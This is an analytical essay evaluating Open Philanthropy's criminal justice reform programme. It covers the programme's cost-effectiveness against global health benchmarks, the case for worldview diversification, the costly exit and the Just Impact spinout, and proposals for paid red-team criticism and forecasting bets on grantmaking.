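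These totals are useful only as a rough ranking. The author said that each grant in several categories was split evenly among them, but the largest categories, including an additional one for advocacy, add up to about $285 million. The 395 grants totaled only $151 million, so the category totals must count many dollars more than once.

The reply mainly criticised Open Philanthropy for neglecting public safety, and cited the Pew Charitable Trusts as a better model. Pew worked mostly with state governments and concentrated on conservatives, assuming that liberals already agreed. It presented reform as a way to protect the public and control costs, and preferred states where a well-placed politician would champion the bill. In 2007, Texas legislators put about $240 million into treatment and other alternatives and held another $230 million in reserve for new prisons, which the state turned out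 not to need. Advocates then used Texas's reputation for being tough on crime to win over other Republican states. Open Philanthropy gave Pew's programme $3 million, but it spent nearly as much on city projects as on state ones and favoured groups led by people who had been in prison.

The Pew comparison suggests that reform can cost far less than Sempere's figure of $2 billion to $20 billion, at least when a state's politicians already want to save money. But it also weakens the defence of Open Philanthropy's grants, because most of that money went to a different strategy. The movement-building argument is incomplete, because the reply gives no estimate of how much more likely or less expensive the movement would make later victories, and without one, any disappointing programme could be defended as groundwork.

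### What became of the campaigns

About $150 million went to ordinary grantmaking. At $245 per QALY, the malaria charity could have produced about 610,000 QALYs with that money. In Sempere's model, an averted prison year is worth 1.9 QALYs on average, so the grants had to avert about 320,000 years of incarceration to match that. This is equivalent to reducing the number of people locked up by 1 percent for about 16 years.

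The test is much harder under Open Philanthropy's official values. At $50,000 per prison year and a 1,000x bar, the programme had to avert 3 million prison years, equivalent to a 10 percent reduction in the prison population lasting about 15 years. In 2014, staff had named a cut of about that size as a reasonable near-term goal, but to pass this test the grants would have to cause all of it. The two tests differ so much because Sempere thought prison was worse, and malaria prevention more expensive, than the official values implied.

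National figures can't show whether the programme passed the easier test. The number of people in state and federal prisons fell from about 1.4 million at the end of 2019 to 1.2 million two years later, largely because of the pandemic, and then rose in both 2022 and 2023. An effect of 1 percent would be too small to detect among changes of that size. The decline before 2020 began too early for the grants to explain it. A fair evaluation would need to compare places where the grantees worked with similar places where they did not.

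The opportunity for federal reform produced less than reformers had hoped. The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, shortened some mandatory sentences and let some federal prisoners earn earlier release, but federal prisons hold only about one in eight American prisoners. The Act is also poor evidence about the grants, because Cockburn's strategy concentrated on states and local prosecutors.

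The movement-building reply credited funded groups with helping to elect four reforming prosecutors:

| Prosecutor | Place | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Chesa Boudin | San Francisco | Voters recalled him in June 2022 |
| George Gascón | Los Angeles County | He lost his bid for re-election in 2024 |
| Kim Foxx | Cook County, Illinois | She did not run again in 2024 |
| Satana Deberry | Durham, North Carolina | She won a second term in 2022 |

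Boudin held office for about two and a half years. In his Rikers model, Sempere assumed that a successful campaign would bring its benefits forward by 5 to 20 years, but a prosecutor's policies can end as soon as a successor takes office. The recall fits the warning in the reply that voters would turn against reform if they came to associate it with crime. It doesn't show that Boudin's policies caused crime to rise, and according to the reply, voters overestimated the increase. It is also unclear how many of these candidates would have lost without the funded groups, since other donors backed reforming prosecutors in the same years.

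The grants are more clearly connected to Rikers. Sempere found three, worth about $5 million in total, that supported the campaign to close the jail complex. New York planned to replace it with four smaller jails by August 2027. By early 2025 those jails were years behind schedule, and a commission advising the city had concluded that the plan would miss that date. Sempere's revised 20 to 70 percent chance of closure by 2027 now looks too high. A late closure would still count in his model, which measures the benefit by how much sooner the jail closes than it otherwise would have.

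Supporters of movement funding can cite other victories. Bridgespan, which advises nonprofits and donors, interviewed more than 40 movement leaders, funders and others, and examined Florida's Amendment 4. The 2018 amendment lifted the state's ban on voting by people with felony convictions and was the largest single addition to the American electorate since the Voting Rights Act of 1965. This is good evidence that such movements can win, but the amendment expanded voting rights, so it would add little to an estimate based on years of incarceration.

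The former contractor suggested a different measure of success: how much money other funders had committed. By 2021 other major funders had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the field, and Robinson and Berger hoped that Just Impact would attract more. This money is a sign of support, but it is also a cost of reform, and its value depends on what those donors would otherwise have funded.

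### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. As an example, he compared bednets with campaigns against cages for hens. GiveWell estimated that bednets could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, and Karnofsky estimated that the campaigns could improve hens' lives for about one cent per hen-year. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen-year matters as much as a human year, but none if chickens do not matter morally. More evidence about costs cannot settle how much chickens matter.

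Karnofsky's argument for dividing the money relies on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews and the funder has ten equal sums. One sum does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others, and giving any worldview ten times as much only doubles the good done. Putting everything into the best one yields 10 units, while giving each worldview one sum yields 5 plus 9, or 14. He also imagined that people with different values, before they knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ended up with the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. On his assumptions about diminishing returns, the agreement would leave the rich person 50 percent worse off but the others far better off.

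He limited the argument to worldviews of roughly similar expected value. If one worldview offered opportunities orders of magnitude better than another's, diminishing returns would probably not justify splitting funds between them. He also noted that returns to cash transfers for the very poor hardly diminish.

The argument for worldview diversification applies poorly to criminal justice reform. Bednets and prison reform both help people alive today, and someone who gives every person's welfare equal weight can compare them on one scale, however roughly. The disagreement is mostly about facts, such as how likely a campaign is to succeed. Sempere conceded that the grants belonged to the global health and wellbeing portfolio, where a single bar already applied, so in theory worldview diversification did not exempt them from comparison. He still had a "weak impression" that worldview diversification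 had started as an approximation to expected value and turned into "a peace pact between different cause areas". Under such a pact, people have little reason to compare programmes, and a weak one can keep its budget.

Sempere proposed comparing causes as well as possible and rebalancing regularly until the last dollar spent on each did about the same amount of good. Suppose a funder has $100 million for two causes. Spending $*x* million on health does 60√*x* units of good, and spending it on reform does 20√*x*. The next million adds about 30/√*x* units in health and 10/√*x* in reform.

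| Health | Reform | Next million in health | Next million in reform | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 4.2 | 1.4 | 566 |
| $90 million | $10 million | 3.2 | 3.2 | 632 |
| $100 million | nothing | 3.0 | very high | 600 |

At an even split, a million dollars does three times as much good in health, so the funder should move money there. The gain stops at $90 million, where the marginal returns are equal. Reform should still get some money, because its best opportunities do more good than health's weakest ones. If the health charities could instead absorb very large sums at a steady 1,000x, reform should get money only for grants above 1,000x.

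Open Philanthropy had accepted a version of this rule. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that it stopped adding money to a cause when returns fell strongly or were clearly worse than it could get elsewhere, "whichever comes first". In practice, staff used rough comparisons with cash or asked whether a grant would strengthen its field, and they had enough money to make every grant that passed. Having enough money is a simpler explanation for the slow response than a peace pact. A funder that can afford everything it likes doesn't have to take money from health to pay for reform, and it can easily overlook the real cost, which is what the money could have done later.

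In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) developed the complaint for a funder that gives each cause a fixed amount every year. Suppose that in the first year the last million dollars would buy 10 units of progress in cause A or 2 in cause B, and in the second year 4 in A or 6 in B. Moving a million from B to A in the first year, and from A to B in the second, gains 6 units in A and 4 in B, which is an improvement whatever the causes' relative importance. Sempere acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's real system was probably more sophisticated, and that finding such trades would require much better estimates across causes.

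Richard Ngo replied under the post that a single worldview with a fixed annual budget would have the same problem, and that borrowing between years would solve it. He was wary of borrowing between worldviews because separate budgets were meant to protect each worldview from the others' mistakes. A worldview whose adherents grew steadily more alarmed about AI, for example, might keep borrowing from animal welfare and never repay. When Sempere cited the U-turn on criminal justice as a sign that the system was a historical accident, Ngo answered that any system should change course when people have new thoughts about a topic.

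Another commenter, MichaelStJules, argued that budgets should go to worldviews, defined by their values, rather than to cause areas, and that Open Philanthropy was trying to approximate this. On that reading, prison reform would need more than being a different cause from malaria to justify a separate budget. It would need the support of a distinct moral outlook, such as one that recognised a special duty to fellow citizens. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that such views arguably deserved some weight, though it had historically been sceptical of them. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current account of the policy, lists weighing income and life span against "expansion of rights" as one of the judgement calls donors face. A donor who valued freedom from prison as a right, beyond its effect on the prisoner's welfare, could reasonably fund reform at a higher cost per QALY.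 Open Philanthropy's published test for the grants included no separate allowance for such a right.

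## The exit, Just Impact and the lessons for other programmes

Open Philanthropy closed the programme 28 months after it raised its bar for grants. It gave roughly $100 million in that time, which Sempere saw as two "golden parachutes": about $50 million for grantees in 2019 and another $50 million for the departing staff in 2021. Open Philanthropy disputed that the 2019 funding was a golden parachute.

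### What Open Philanthropy spent after July 2019

Sempere relied on Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, which showed a jump in the second half of 2019. In a comment under his post, Open Philanthropy explained that the list usually shows the whole of a multi-year grant in its first year. Three yearly payments of $3 million starting in 2019 would appear as a $9 million grant in 2019 and nothing in later years. The programme's budget stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, and it spent $24 million in 2019.

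This answers the charge of a spending spike but hardly changes the total. Half of the 2019 spending and the full budgets for 2020 and 2021 add up to about $62 million, and the seed grant to Just Impact brings that to $112 million. Sempere's figure is a little lower because he counted grants when Open Philanthropy committed the money, and some of the later payments were probably for grants it had committed to before July 2019.

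Sempere accepted the accounting but asked why the commitments had grown longer at that point, since earlier grants had not been front-loaded to the same extent. He wrote his reply as an imaginary dialogue that ends with Open Philanthropy's side shrugging. Data in his own post partly answer the question. Recorded grants in some of Open Philanthropy's other causes also rose in 2019, so the reason was probably not specific to criminal justice.

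The accounting explanation also strengthens part of his criticism. In the months after the July post, the team signed several large grants that used up some of the 2020 and 2021 budgets in advance. Open Philanthropy had just concluded that this kind of money probably did more good elsewhere. Renewing the grants year by year would have left it free to redirect the money, but would have made planning harder for grantees.

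By Cockburn's own estimate of 250x, the $62 million did about as much good as $16 million would have at 1,000x. The delay therefore cost the equivalent of about $46 million, minus any money Open Philanthropy had already promised.

### The spinout and the case for a slow exit

Robinson and Berger gave the higher bar as the main reason for leaving. Open Philanthropy had been discussing a different structure for more than a year, and wanted to put more money into work such as bednets and reducing air pollution in South Asia. But Robinson and Berger were impressed with the criminal justice team and preferred a spinout to closing the work down. They credited the team with influencing the field's priorities and attracting other major donors.

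The team consisted of Cockburn and Jesse Rothman. Their seed funding was meant to last three and a half years, until about May 2025, and Open Philanthropy did not rule out giving more. The funding came to roughly $14 million a year, over 40% less than the old budget.

Open Philanthropy defended this gradual exit in its reply to Sempere. Some grantees had turned down larger grants because they feared a sudden change of priorities would force them to fire staff and abandon projects. Good programme officers have other job options and may avoid a funder that could drop their cause. Staff weighed these risks, and the possible damage to the field, against the cost of spending more below the bar. They had never set expectations for an exit before, and thought they had struck an appropriate balance.

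They also conceded that they might have earned the same trust with less money and more staff time. At the time, Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but was struggling to expand its staff, and other projects took priority.

The concession makes it reasonable to ask whether $50 million was too much. At 250x, the seed grant does as much good as $12.5 million at 1,000x, a loss of $37.5 million. To make up for that, a reputation for orderly exits would have to improve $3.75 billion of later grants by 1 percent, or $750 million by 5 percent. This is possible for a funder of Open Philanthropy's size, but much of its giving passes through GiveWell and depends little on recruiting programme officers. A smaller parting grant, such as one more year of the ordinary budget at half the cost, would also have earned some of the same trust.

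Sempere worried about the precedent, because a funder can try fewer new causes if leaving one costs this much. He doubted that Open Philanthropy would have agreed in advance to $100 million of exit grants. He was also uncomfortable that the spinout advanced the programme officers' careers even though the funder was leaving their cause. Readers of his draft replied that this might make it easier to hire talented staff.

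He also offered two ordinary explanations for the delay. Open Philanthropy had presented the programme as a bet on Cockburn, so ending it would have been socially awkward. Its leaders may also have had better things to do than reallocate $100 million, such as exploring new causes or working with other billionaires. The second explanation fits Open Philanthropy's account of its staff shortage.

### What Just Impact raised from others

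Open Philanthropy also argued that Just Impact could attract enough money from other donors to lift the seed grant above the bar. If the work was worth 250x, each seed dollar had to bring in three more to reach 1,000x. Open Philanthropy lists the seed grant at $52 million, so Just Impact would have to raise $156 million from other donors. Even this assumes that their money would otherwise have done no good. One commenter pointed out that those donors might have paid for crime prevention abroad instead.

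Just Impact Advisors is the trading name of the Accountable Justice Action Fund, a nonprofit founded in 2017. Cockburn was its unpaid treasurer while she worked at Open Philanthropy. The fund has to publish its accounts, but not the names of its donors. The figures below come from its tax filings and from ProPublica's compilation of them, *Accountable Justice Action Fund*.

| Year to August | Contributions received | Grants made | Net assets at year end |
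|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $19.9 million | $7.4 million | $16.5 million |
| 2023 | $11.5 million | $5.4 million | $21.2 million |
| 2024 | $2.1 million | $5.0 million | $17.4 million |

Very little of this income can be traced to anyone except Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Accountable Justice Action Fund*, which draws on tax filings, lists $44.15 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund between 2020 and 2024, and $100,000 from one other grantmaker. The $11.5 million listed for 2023 almost exactly matches the contributions Just Impact received in the year to August 2023. The list would not include gifts from individuals, but if the $11.5 million was paid within that financial year, individuals gave no more than $25,000 that year.

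Just Impact also runs a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend grants to charities. InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *Just Impact Fund*, reports that the National Philanthropic Trust administers the fund and that donors can stay anonymous. According to Cockburn's biography at the National Center for Family Philanthropy (NCFP), the fund launched in 2022 with $50 million from Open Philanthropy. Many of its grants may have passed on that seed funding, so they are poor evidence of new money.

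InfluenceWatch also credits the fund with advising on more than $250 million in grants, but this is probably Cockburn's career total. It attributes more than $150 million to her years at Open Philanthropy and another $100 million to other donors she worked with, which adds up to the same amount.

The best evidence for leverage is Just Impact's own count of what other funders committed on its advice. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), which covers the year to August 2023, it reported more than $30 million in multi-year commitments made in 2022. The following year's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives a figure of more than $5 million for 2023. The total is about $35 million, less than a quarter of the $156 million required. If all of it was new money that would otherwise have achieved nothing, it would raise the return on the seed grant from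 250x to about 420x. Later commitments could improve the result, but only if they were far larger than those of 2023.

It is also hard to know how much of the $35 million was due to Just Impact, because other rich donors were already funding reform. In January 2021, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced a similar spinout called the Just Trust, with $350 million. Inside Philanthropy's *CZI’s Justice Reform Spinoff Has Ambitious Goals* (2022) noted that each spinout was run by the former head of its parent's reform programme. With donors this large, an adviser may influence who receives grants without increasing total funding.

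Open Philanthropy's seed funding was due to run out in 2025, and no public record shows whether it gave more. The most recent grants listed in Kindora's *Accountable Justice Action Fund* total about $2.9 million. Kindora dates them to 2026, but its labels appear to run a year ahead of the tax filings, so the grants probably belong to the year to August 2025. About half of the money went to the progressive Working Families Party's national political action committee for criminal justice reform.

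Just Impact could have kept operating in 2026 without a renewal. It had $17.4 million in August 2024 and had spent $6.9 million over the previous year, so it could have continued at that rate until early 2027 with no new income. It signed its returns for 2023 and 2024 in July of the following year. If it keeps to that schedule, its accounts for the year to August 2026 won't appear until mid-2027. The balance of the donor-advised fund and the names of its donors aren't public either.

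### What Open Philanthropy learned

Sempere guessed that most of the experience from the programme would stay with the people who ran it, and doubted that the lessons had carried over to other work, such as advocacy for pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy staff disagreed, replying that six years of working closely with Cockburn had taught them a lot about funding policy and advocacy, and that they expected to use it in other areas. Cockburn was also a major reason they began to give more weight to the quality of a grantee's leadership. They admitted they might have learned these things anyway, but she was their first programme officer, so much of their early learning came from working with her.

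These claims are difficult to check from outside, and the reply gave no example of a later grant that went better as a result. A more concrete change came when Open Philanthropy launched programmes on South Asian air quality and global aid policy and said it expected to work in each field for at least five years. Staff attributed this directly to their experience of setting expectations.

With a stated minimum, grantees and new staff can plan ahead and know when the funder may reconsider. If Open Philanthropy had made the same promise when it announced Cockburn's appointment in June 2015, it could have left in mid-2020 without breaking its word. That was almost a year and a half before the actual exit, a difference of about $35 million at $25 million a year. But the promise doesn't commit the funder to a review after five years, and it makes an early exit harder if the funding bar rises again.

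Robinson and Berger called the spinout a "valuable experiment" and imagined that Open Philanthropy might one day focus on choosing causes and starting programmes, then regularly turn mature ones into independent organisations.

Open Philanthropy has since handed over other programmes differently, by passing them to existing organisations. In 2024 it announced that the Centre for Effective Altruism would take back the funding of effective altruism student groups, which it had handled before 2022. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy passed most of its funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos, which already supported them. Kairos announced a single fellowship to replace Open Philanthropy's scheme and one of its own (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*).

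Open Philanthropy explained that it generally preferred to move small grant programmes elsewhere when it could, and that student organisers benefited from more active support than it had been able to give. Its view of the groups' value had not changed. It left criminal justice reform, by contrast, because it had found better uses for the money, and it set up a new organisation for its departing staff. Open Philanthropy didn't mention Just Impact in the 2025 announcement, so there is no good reason to credit the decision to that experiment.

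### Red teams and bets

Sempere thought that anyone who had spotted the problem in 2017 would have struggled to tell Open Philanthropy in a useful way, and would have had little incentive to try. He proposed that whenever Open Philanthropy put substantial money into a new cause, it offer a prize for the best criticism from a red team, a group that looks for flaws in a plan, and a larger bounty if the criticism changed its decision.

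Payment would help with a problem that Gooen described in the comments. Many of the people best able to evaluate Open Philanthropy hope to receive its money one day, so public criticism is risky for them. Open Philanthropy proved more tolerant than he expected. Its representative Aaron Gertler saw an earlier, less carefully worded draft of Sempere's post and recommended publishing it. But potential critics can't count on that response.

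A red team would also need access to confidential information. Gooen pointed out that a funder's mistakes often involve judgements about particular people, such as an incompetent chief executive, and that these judgements would be awkward to publish. An outsider using public documents could still have tested the general case for the programme, for example with Roodman's published 2017 value for averting a year in prison.

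Sempere also proposed betting on the funder's future judgements. Open Philanthropy's staff already made about one forecast per $1 million they gave away, but the officers responsible for the grants wrote and graded these themselves. The forecasts were mostly about individual grants, and staff used them to learn afterwards. Sempere wanted outsiders to bet, before Open Philanthropy acted, on larger questions such as whether it would come to regret entering a cause or what its funding bar would be in a given year.

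A forecast of the bar could have been especially useful. Suppose that in 2018 forecasters had put the chance of the bar rising from 100x to 1,000x within a year at 60 percent. A dollar held back until then would be worth 640x on average (0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100). A reform grant at 250x would pass the current 100x bar, but Open Philanthropy would do better to wait.

Sempere thought that the simplest approach in 2018 would have been for Open Philanthropy to state how likely a grant was to succeed and let a few trusted advisers bet against it. Success could be defined loosely, for example as a named employee later judging the grant worthwhile. Advisers who kept winning would have more money to give away, so the bets could do some good even if Open Philanthropy ignored them.

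He listed several obstacles. The system would be hard to organise at scale, and most prediction markets were illegal in the United States. People might manipulate an open market if they knew the funder was paying attention to it. Participants would also want interest on money tied up for years, and advisers who had bet against a grant would gain if it failed. He also noted that if Open Philanthropy had enough staff time to build such a system, it could probably have watched the criminal justice programme more closely in the first place. A representative of Manifold, a prediction market whose users could turn its tokens into charitable donations, offered to help but said the company did not understand grantmaking well enough to know what to build.

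Both remedies would have been more useful before July 2019 than after. Berger's post that month gave Open Philanthropy the warning it needed, but it still took more than two years to leave. A red team could have repeated the warning, but a date for deciding whether to continue might have sped up the exit more. Open Philanthropy's reply to Sempere's critique did not take up either proposal, and the organisation does not appear to have credited either one for any later change.
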